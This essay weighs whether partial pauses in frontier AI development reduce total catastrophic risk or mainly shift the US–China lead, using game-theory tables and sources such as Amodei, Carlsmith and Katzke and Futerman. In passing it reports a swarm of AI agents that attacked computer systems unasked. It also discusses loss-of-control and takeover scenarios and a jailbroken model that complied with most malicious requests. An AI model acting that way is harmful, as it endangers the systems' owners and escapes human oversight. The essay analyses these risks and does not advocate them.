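# Does partial restraint in AI development reduce total risk, or does relative position decide the outcome?

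## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Restraint in AI development means slowing or stopping work on more capable AI systems, usually so that work on their safety can catch up. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems, and no single authority can regulate all of them. Any restraint in the near future is therefore likely to be partial, meaning limited in who takes part, how long it lasts or what it covers. Some analysts think partial restraint still makes a catastrophe less likely. Others think it mainly changes who is ahead, and that who is ahead matters more.

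In an example with invented numbers, the company with the most capable models is about to train its next one, and its own researchers estimate a 20 percent chance that this model will cause a catastrophe. Three more months of safety work would lower that chance to 15 percent. The nearest rival is six months behind. If the company pauses to do the work while the rival carries on as before, its lead will shrink from six months to three. An argument about whether to pause therefore has to address both the lower chance of catastrophe and the smaller lead.

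Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts both points. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that developers need to slow down, but that stopping is undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, he called the delay very substantial, since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement.

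A longer pause is harder to judge. Suppose the company in the example pauses for nine months, which lowers the risk from its own model to 8 percent. The rival catches up after six months and trains a comparable model first, with less care and a 30 percent risk. Whether the pause makes the world safer depends on whether a company that trains the first model safely can then protect the world from the next dangerous one. If it can, only the first model's risk counts; otherwise, the world has to survive both models.

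| Company's decision | Risk from its own model | Position afterward | Total risk if only the first model counts | Total risk if both models count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20% | 6 months ahead | 20% | 44% |
| Three-month pause | 15% | 3 months ahead | 15% | about 41% |
| Nine-month pause | 8% | 3 months behind | 30% | about 36% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each model safely, assuming the two failures are independent. Without a pause, the chance of getting through both is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, which leaves a 44 percent risk. The nine-month pause is the worst choice in one column and the best in the other.

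In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley reasons as if only the first model counts. He thinks stopping alone is a bad bet for a developer that sees an 80 percent chance of things going right if it moves quickly itself and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. On those figures, stopping raises the risk from 20 to 40 percent. But if both developers' models count, the risk is 52 percent if the developer goes ahead and still 40 percent if it stops.

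### Total risk and relative position

Total risk is the probability that any developer's AI causes a catastrophe. A company can make its own model much safer and still leave total risk unchanged or even increase it, as the nine-month pause does in one column of the table.

The central catastrophe in this debate is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, focuses on the extreme version, in which AI systems kill or disempower humanity. Total risk also includes catastrophic misuse by people, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen.

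Relative position is how far a developer or state is ahead of or behind its rivals in AI capability. A lead is usually measured as the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others is called a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of a few months is not that large today, but the worry is that it could become so if AI systems take over the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

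Domination by a hostile state is better weighed separately from total risk, even though it would be terrible and some people would call it a catastrophe. If total risk included it, anyone who feared the rival enough could conclude from the definition alone that relative position decides the outcome.

Two more terms describe the drawbacks of restraint. The safety cost is the speed or capability a developer gives up to be safer. An overhang is unused computing power or methods that build up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability after it, so the pause may gain less time than it appears to.

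### Forms of restraint

Restraint is unilateral when one actor holds back and its rivals don't match it, and joint when several actors hold back, each on condition that the others do. The same measure can be both. For example, a law that slows every AI company in the United States is joint from the companies' perspective but unilateral from the country's.

Carlsmith distinguishes two forms of restraint by a single actor, "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race". Burning a lead means using the time gained by being ahead to slow down and work on safety while still staying in front, as the three-month pause does. The time available is limited to the size of the lead, which may be small if everyone is racing to build one. Dropping out means holding back even if that means falling behind. A developer might do this because the danger is too great, because it refuses to be the one that destroys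 humanity even if someone else will, or because it wants to ease the pressure on others. Those who stay in the race continue to create risk. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation but regards restraint between countries as the hardest case, because there is no world government to impose it and he is not sure that one would be desirable.

The plan Amodei (2026) set out in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* similarly brings in more participants at each step. The first step is for each company to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to unilaterally. This access lets outsiders check whether a promised slowdown is real, though it doesn't slow development by itself. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

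Pauses also vary widely in length, from Anthropic's six weeks, through the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for, to an open-ended halt. A pause can end on a set date or when a condition is met. Carlsmith prefers conditions that apply again at each new level of capability, and thinks it misleading to picture one long pause after which the race resumes as before. Amodei also uses the word "pacing" for something short of a halt, in which training continues but companies take the time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Connor Martin, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), attributes the preference for pacing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will eventually build the technology, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical.

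Restraint can apply to training, release or internal use. Limits on training slow the growth of capability. Limits on release keep a finished model from the public, but its developer may still use it, including to build the next one, unless internal use is also limited. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Anthropic delayed training, paused the general release of new advanced models and set a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

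A training delay directly reduces the leader's advantage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) explains that a release delay may not, because rivals learn from released models, partly by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If US companies hold their models back for six months, their followers lose about six months of new material to learn from. The drawback is that capabilities inside the leading companies grow as fast as before.

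### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Whether partial restraint can spread depends on how each side would respond to the other's choice. In game theory, a player's best reply is the option that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. An outcome is stable when each side's choice is a best reply to the other's, so that neither gains by changing its choice alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff, and the second is developer B's.

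| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only stable outcome is therefore that both race and get 3 each, although both would get 6 if they both restrained. Carlsmith gives two reasons why AI developers might face such payoffs: each expects its own AI to be safer than its competitor's, and each wants to be the winner if there is no catastrophe.

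In a stag hunt, each side does best by doing what the other does, whether that is restraint or racing. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. In this second table, also invented, the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 4 instead of 8.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

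Now A prefers to restrain if B does, and there are two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a mutual race. The outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. A side that expects the other to race has good reason to race too, so the expectation of a race produces one.

The 8 could fall to 4 because a catastrophe would hit the winner as well. Carlsmith illustrates this with a 50 percent chance of extinction if your side alone rushes to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), 60 percent if the rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Turning those chances into payoffs requires a value for each outcome, and the ones used here are invented: 0 for extinction, 100 for a surviving world that your side leads, 40 for one that the rival leads, and 70 for a shared one. Rushing while the rival holds back is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and mutual restraint is worth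 0.9 × 70 = 63, so restraint is the best reply to restraint. If you value a shared world at only 50, mutual restraint falls to 45 and rushing is the better reply.

In both versions, the best reply to a rushing rival is to rush, because holding back yields 0.4 × 40 = 16, while rushing with an even chance of getting there first yields 33. So the same beliefs about the danger can produce a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on how much each side minds sharing the future.

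Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. That description fits a stag hunt at least as well, since each side in a stag hunt prefers to hold back if it believes the other will, and believable assurance is therefore enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by going ahead even if it knows the other will hold back, so only an enforceable agreement or some other change in the payoffs helps.

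Real rivals may be playing neither game. Carlsmith notes that if each side's rushing adds its own danger to the other's, restraint can be a side's best choice whatever the other does. He also notes that a player who doesn't believe in the danger at all will race regardless, and would not even prefer that everyone slow down.

### Why the question is urgent, and what the answer depends on

The question became urgent in 2026, when leaders of AI companies began asking to slow AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, citing AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, objected just as quickly, saying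 that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. Qi (2026) reports his remark, citing Reuters, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Who is right depends first on how much the risk falls during a delay. In the opening example, the pause was beneficial only because three months reduced the risk by five percentage points. However high the risk is, waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk fast enough to outweigh the delay's other harms. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a great deal from present models about what goes wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to learn much from.

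The answer also depends on what a lead is worth. A careful developer can use a lead as time to work on safety, or keep it as a margin over a rival whose victory it may fear, but each month used for safety work shrinks that margin. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US would need to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer.

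How rivals would respond remains uncertain. The rival in the example carried on at the same speed, but a real one might slow down because it has less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American ones. A rival might also agree to restrain itself in return, which is one hope behind the talks that Washington and Beijing have agreed to hold, or it might refuse. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). But Gao left open the possibility of restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals.

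## The case that relative position decides the outcome

People who put relative position first rarely deny that AI is dangerous, but they think the world after advanced AI will depend mainly on who had it first. On this view, a country or company that slows down alone gives up what matters most. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against the view but reconstructs it carefully. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In the paper's sense, an actor is racing when its decisions about AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. Its two priorities are then to avoid anything that slows its own development and to slow its competitors.

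### The premises and what follows from them

The argument assumes that powerful AI is feasible soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. According to a forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he then argues that AGI would speed up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would follow about a year later. If these systems were decades away, a few months' lead today would matter little, because a country that fell behind could catch up. But people who want to slow down usually also think that powerful AI is close, so the premise makes the question urgent without favoring either side.

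The argument also depends on advanced AI producing economic and military power. If AI can do most kinds of work, the country that controls it can advance its economy and technology faster than others, and can then build a stronger military. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives a near-term example. In April 2026, selected partners got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A state that got such a model first could use it to break into its rivals' infrastructure. Critics dispute whether any lead would be large enough for one country to dominate others.

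The argument also requires that it matter which state holds this power. To a government that cares only about its own country, it matters if the holder is a rival. The claim that the whole world should want one side to win is stronger, because it depends on how each side would use its victory.

Finally, the argument depends on rivals being unwilling to stop. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Even Amodei, who proposed a slowdown, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't join in, according to Qi.

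Not every conclusion needs all of these premises. The case against a unilateral pause depends on rivals continuing, since relative positions would stay roughly the same if they paused too. The case for restricting China's access to advanced chips requires only that a lead is worth having. Such restrictions are compatible with slowing down, and Amodei recommends both. The case against a joint pause that each side could verify also requires that being ahead is worth more than the safety the pause would bring.

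There are also three different fears behind the view, and people often run them together.

| Argument | What a leading rival might do | Does the leader's political system matter? | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Dominate other states | No, any hostile leader is a threat | Ground lost during a pause is hard to recover |
| Values | Entrench authoritarian rule | Yes | The better side would use its power better, and its lead would last |
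| Safety | Lose control of its AI or let others misuse it | Only if it affects how careful developers are | The present leader is more careful than its rival, and stays so |

### From an essay to US policy

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page at Aalborg University. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. The chapter has separate sections on military advantage, "the authoritarian peril", and the claim that a healthy lead will be decisive for safety.

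That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, according to the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. This security argument depends on China racing too. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an essay by a freelance journalist, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", but the sentence quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* is about critical technologies in general, with the leader varying from one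 to another, so it is weak evidence of a Chinese race to AGI.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. At a House hearing on the plan in January 2026, White House technology director Michael Kratsios defended an order against state AI rules and described US efforts to "push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere. Both policies fit the racer's first priority, which is to remove whatever might slow its own development. But according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing, Kratsios defended the order on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws favors the largest companies. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairing the hearing, linked American leadership to national security and the Chinese Communist Party. *US lawmakers warn next revolution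 in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support for staying ahead as bipartisan at a congressional hearing in June.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper presents the choice as two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips, stopped smuggling and the use of foreign data centers, and curbed distillation by Chinese companies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster in its economy and military, and wins customers abroad with cheaper products.

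The paper's confidence in the first scenario is based on the American lead in chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check the paper's figures but not to dismiss its argument. For the debate over restraint, it matters more that nearly all the paper's recommendations would widen the lead by slowing China, and that few of them require American companies to take less care.

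In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson used this argument against a pause. He said on CNN that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." He also supported independent auditors and expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

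Johnson's view is hard to reconcile with a concern only for relative position. A voluntary six-month slowdown by every leading American company would set the country back as much as a six-month legal moratorium. One possible difference is that companies could end a voluntary slowdown as soon as China came close, whereas a law might take longer to repeal.

Bessent has been blunter, though he doesn't oppose every safety measure either. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI developers liable for what they build. He objected that the developers wanted to slow down together and be excused from liability (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The next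 day, *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that he was open to discussing shared risks with China. By October he was criticizing AI "alarmism" but conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

### The security argument: being dominated

Bessent said on September 8 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away" on AI, and indicated that America's large defense budget would not protect the country.

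His warning is about China pulling away, which would be a much bigger change than a six-month American lead shrinking to three. It supports "we can't pause" only if a small loss of position could grow into a large one. The reason usually given is recursive self-improvement. If it is fast enough, a pause just before it takes off could greatly weaken the US position. Anthropic adds that a lead in computing power speeds up the process, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods.

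Supporters disagree about whether there is a point at which someone wins. Aschenbrenner's idea of a decisive advantage implies that there is. Anthropic thinks the word "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line, and it expects the contest to continue. If it does, whoever pauses briefly would lose some advantage for a time, but not necessarily everything.

A deeper problem for the security argument is that China can make it too. NDTV Profit reports that Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, and that this is why it is so committed to leading in AI. Gao doesn't speak for the government, but if Beijing reasons as he does, American efforts to dominate AI are part of why China won't pause.

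Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the same objection in the form of a game. They begin with payoffs that they think capture the racing view. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is always the best reply. They then make two changes:

- They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely.
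- They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring domination.

The first change lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1, but racing is still the best reply to a racing rival because holding back yields 0. Racing would stop being the best reply only if the danger were great enough to push the payoff for a mutual race below 0. The second change removes the reason to start a race, because racing against a restrained rival now yields 3, the same as holding back.

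A lot therefore depends on whether China would race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival that is certain to race regardless. They think no rival is certain to do so, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. As evidence that no AGI race was under way in 2025, they cite low government investment in the most advanced systems and the many leading models that anyone could download.

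By contrast, Anthropic said in 2026 that Beijing had spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and semiconductors, and that Chinese companies had begun to keep their best models to themselves. It also noted that China's big chip programs began years before American export controls, which suggests that China's ambitions don't depend on American pressure. But the evidence on openness is mixed, since Qi quotes a JPMorgan analysis that describes a run of free Chinese models last summer that came close to the best American models. None of this shows what China would do if the United States offered to slow down, because a country trying to catch up with a rival that is speeding ahead might still be willing to stop if the rival stopped.

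### The values argument: authoritarian control that lasts

Someone who doesn't expect China to conquer anyone might still care a great deal about who leads in AI. "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this," Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. *Summary of Situational Awareness* raises the concern that a Chinese superintelligence could make a totalitarian world regime stable.

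Powerful AI could make such a regime last by taking over the work of surveillance and repression. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments needed people for this work in the past, which limited their reach. It cites the facial recognition, biometric data collection and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang as an early version of automated repression, and says China's exports of such technology already help other autocrats stifle dissent. It also expects the countries that build the most advanced systems to shape the rules for using them.

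A lead does less for people inside China than this suggests. A government can automate repression at home with models a year or two behind the world's best. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, China gets the equivalent of America's 2028 models in 2029 or 2030, so its citizens gain a year or two at most from any one advance. Anthropic's case is stronger for people outside China, because in that scenario Chinese AI companies win few customers beyond a narrow group of autocracies, and democracies have time to set international norms.

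A democratic winner also might not use overwhelming power well. A person or small group that controlled AGI could try to use it for world domination, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list among the catastrophic risks of AI. This could happen in any country. Supporters of the values argument can reply that liberal democracies need only be substantially less likely than authoritarian states to abuse such power. That seems plausible, but it doesn't establish how much extra danger is worth accepting to help a democracy win. No political system would survive human extinction, and Aschenbrenner himself asks whether the free world will "avoid self-destruction along the way".

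### The safety argument: a less careful developer in front

The third argument is that if careful developers slow down, less careful ones will build the most dangerous systems first. On this view, slowing down would raise total risk even without conquest or tyranny. People who accept this argument and people who favor a pause both want to lower the chance of catastrophe, and they disagree only about how.

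Anthropic gives some evidence that Chinese developers take less care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a 2025 DeepSeek model using a common jailbreaking technique, which is meant to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often release models that users can download and modify, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

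These figures mostly concern misuse. They are much weaker evidence about loss of control, because a company can train its model to refuse harmful requests and still fail to control a far more capable one. The swarm of agents that attacked computer systems in July came from OpenAI, an American company and supposedly one of the careful developers. The evidence supports a real difference in safeguards against misuse, but the difference in loss-of-control risk remains largely unknown.

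Racing can also undermine this argument, because a leader that cuts its safety work to stay in front may end up no more careful than the rival it fears. Anthropic replies that the danger comes from a close race, in which companies feel pressure to release models early and governments hesitate to regulate. A lead of 12 to 24 months would relieve that pressure, and export controls could help create that lead without any cut in safety work at home. This answers the objection only if the leader uses the time for safety.

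Because the safety argument is about total risk, it limits how much a lead is worth. In the opening example, the leader's next model carries a 20 percent risk, or 15 percent after a three-month pause, and the rival's model carries 30 percent. Suppose total risk depends only on whichever model comes first, and the leader would certainly be first if it didn't pause. The pause should still leave it three months ahead, but estimates of a lead are uncertain, so the rival might overtake it. If the chance of that is 20 percent, total risk after a pause is 0.80 × 15 + 0.20 × 30 = 18 percent, which is still lower than the 20 percent without one. The pause stops reducing total risk once the chance of being overtaken reaches one in three.

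That threshold is lower if the security and values arguments are right, because a rival's victory is then a loss even when its AI works safely. The table below uses a loss of 100 for a catastrophe and several invented losses for living under the rival's dominance.

| Loss from the rival's dominance (catastrophe = 100) | Pause is worthwhile if the chance of being overtaken is below |
|---|---|
| 0 (safety argument alone) | 33% |
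| 25 | about 15% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | about 6% |

The last row is based on a literal reading of Bessent's "no day after tomorrow", in which a Chinese victory is as bad as the catastrophe. On these figures, even he should accept a three-month pause if he were at least 95 percent sure that the United States would still be ahead afterward. A longer pause, or one that reduced the risk by less, would have to meet a stricter test.

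## The case that partial restraint reduces total risk

The first argument for slowing down is that it gives safety researchers more time. If developers build more capable systems faster than researchers learn to control them, someone will eventually build one that nobody can control. It is harder to show that slowing down still works when only some developers do it.

### How restraint keeps a developer safe

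In Carlsmith's model of safe development, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize it, a developer is safe as long as its safety range stays above its capability frontier. The safety range is the highest level of capability that the developer knows how to build or deploy safely, and the capability frontier is the highest level it has built or deployed so far.

Safety research raises the safety range, and ordinary AI research raises the frontier. Risk evaluation, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, tracks both levels and forecasts when the frontier will cross the safety range. Restraint holds the frontier back before that happens.

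Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frontier starts at 50 points and rises by 5 a month, while the safety range starts at 60 and rises by 3. The 10-point gap shrinks by 2 a month, so the frontier overtakes the safety range after five months, at 75 points. The other rows show what happens if the developer halves its speed.

| | Frontier's monthly rise | Safety range's monthly rise | When the frontier overtakes the safety range |
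|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5 | 3 | After 5 months, at 75 points |
| Half speed, safety research unaffected | 2.5 | 3 | Never |
| Half speed, safety research slows by a third | 2.5 | 2 | After 20 months, at 100 points |
| Half speed, safety research also slows by half | 2.5 | 1.5 | After 10 months, at 75 points |

The benefit of restraint depends largely on how much safety research slows when AI development does. It would probably slow somewhat, because researchers need advanced models to study and increasingly use them as assistants. If it slows as much as development does, the developer reaches the danger point later but at the same level of capability. If it slows less, the developer can safely build more capable systems than it could at full speed.

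Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect that a slowdown in AI development would slow safety research by less. If racing doubles the speed of development, developers replace each generation of models twice as fast, and safety researchers have half as long to work with it. Slowing down gives them extra months with each generation. Those months may be less productive than the first ones, but safety research still gains unless they are worthless.

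Competition can also draw people and computing power away from safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention reports that OpenAI broke its promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of its computing power. A company could break such a promise for other reasons, so this is only weak evidence that competition has this effect.

Much safety research is of little use unless someone can slow down when it reveals a problem, yet people who favor racing often rely on technical research to keep the race safe. Knowing that the next model is dangerous doesn't help if the company will train it anyway. Even methods for safely using models that nobody fully trusts are expected to work only up to a certain level of capability.

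Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. He expects AI systems to do much of the safety research eventually, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but the time those systems have for it would still matter. He thinks the first few years of a pause would be the most valuable because researchers would make the easiest progress first. He guesses that a large coalition of countries could secure at least those years by controlling computing power. He also wants governments to prepare now so that they can stop AI development if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

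He thinks a particular slowdown could do more harm than good even while a serious risk of losing control remains. It could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, give ground to authoritarian states, or prolong the world's exposure to other dangers that safe AI might reduce.

The model also describes only one developer, which is a major limitation when applying it to partial restraint. A company that stays within its own safety range does not directly keep its rivals within theirs.

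### The other dangers of a race

Loss of control is only one of five catastrophic risks on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list. By a catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. The other four could happen even if every AI system did what its developers intended:

- Someone uses AGI to seize power over the world.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.
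- Rapid changes weaken one part of society after another until they set off a collapse.
- People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because of competition, until they no longer control their own institutions.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others. As an invented example, five independent risks that each had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe would give a combined risk of about 23 percent. If racing raised each chance to 7 percent, the combined risk would be about 30 percent. Small increases in several risks can therefore add up to a large increase in the total.

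The argument for slowing down doesn't depend entirely on how fast safety researchers can work, because technical research can't address every risk. Legislatures also need time to pass laws, institutions need time to adapt, and rivals need time to negotiate. AI may help with some of these tasks, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it can speed them up as much as it speeds up research. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

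The two authors acknowledge a weak point in this argument. Most of these risks are present even if only the other side is racing, so one side's restraint reduces them much only if it also makes the other side less likely to race.

Preventive war, in which a state attacks now to avoid a worse position later, is the risk most closely tied to relative position. A state that expects its rival's AGI to dominate it has a reason to strike before the rival finishes. Making the AGI safe wouldn't remove that reason, because the state would fear an AGI that reliably obeys its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could make nuclear deterrence less stable by locating submarines and missiles, or by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis.

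The likelihood of such a war is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that one would break out. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end the rival's program, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall et al. find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over activity that still looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. An AI race could also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

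### Does racing endanger the racer?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address governments that care only about their own security. They argue that the same two assumptions that make racing to build superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous for any state that races. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and put their own survival first.

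The first danger of racing is war, because a rational rival would see a state's AI project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand the threat, but then the state would have no one to race against. The state could try to keep the project secret, though data centers of that size are difficult to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. A rival that can steal the technology by spying will keep up, while one that can't has more reason to attack.

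If the state avoids a war, it may lose control of what it builds. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers. Katzke and Futerman think AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.

Even a fully controlled superintelligence would be dangerous to the country that built it. The few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. Such a coup could end liberal democracy in a country that had raced to protect it.

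The argument's two assumptions support only some of its conclusions. If superintelligence can overpower any army, losing control of it would be disastrous for its owner, but it is less clear that this would be likely. A state might pull ahead gradually and have time to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see this coming and intervene, and that gradual advances would spread to other countries. Both predictions are plausible, but a supporter of racing can reject them and still accept both assumptions. The danger of war is also uncertain, since a state that puts survival first has a strong reason not to attack a nuclear power.

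A larger gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument is that showing racing is dangerous does not show that holding back is safer. In one of their own examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman agree that a self-interested state would go ahead.

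But the example includes only one of their three dangers. If going ahead also brings an 8 percent chance of war and a 5 percent chance of a coup, and the state considers each as bad as losing control, its chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79 percent. The total risk is therefore about 21 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent from holding back. With a small enough risk of war, going ahead would be the better choice.

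The case for restraint is much stronger if holding back makes China less likely to build the system. An agreement with inspections that cut that chance from 20 to 5 percent would make restraint the safer choice even if loss of control were the only danger. The argument therefore supports joint restraint, which Katzke and Futerman recommend, much better than unilateral restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also connects countries' self-interest with a moratorium on superintelligence.

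The argument also doesn't apply to ordinary technological competition. A government that wants better chips or a stronger AI industry, but doesn't expect superintelligence to decide everything, doesn't make the assumptions that lead to the trap. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage need not include a race to superintelligence.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, objects to the common assumption that if people are racing to build AI, racing must be in their interest. She imagines several cities, each dragging a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so she argues that a city needs a better reason to bring one in than seeing other cities hurry to do so.

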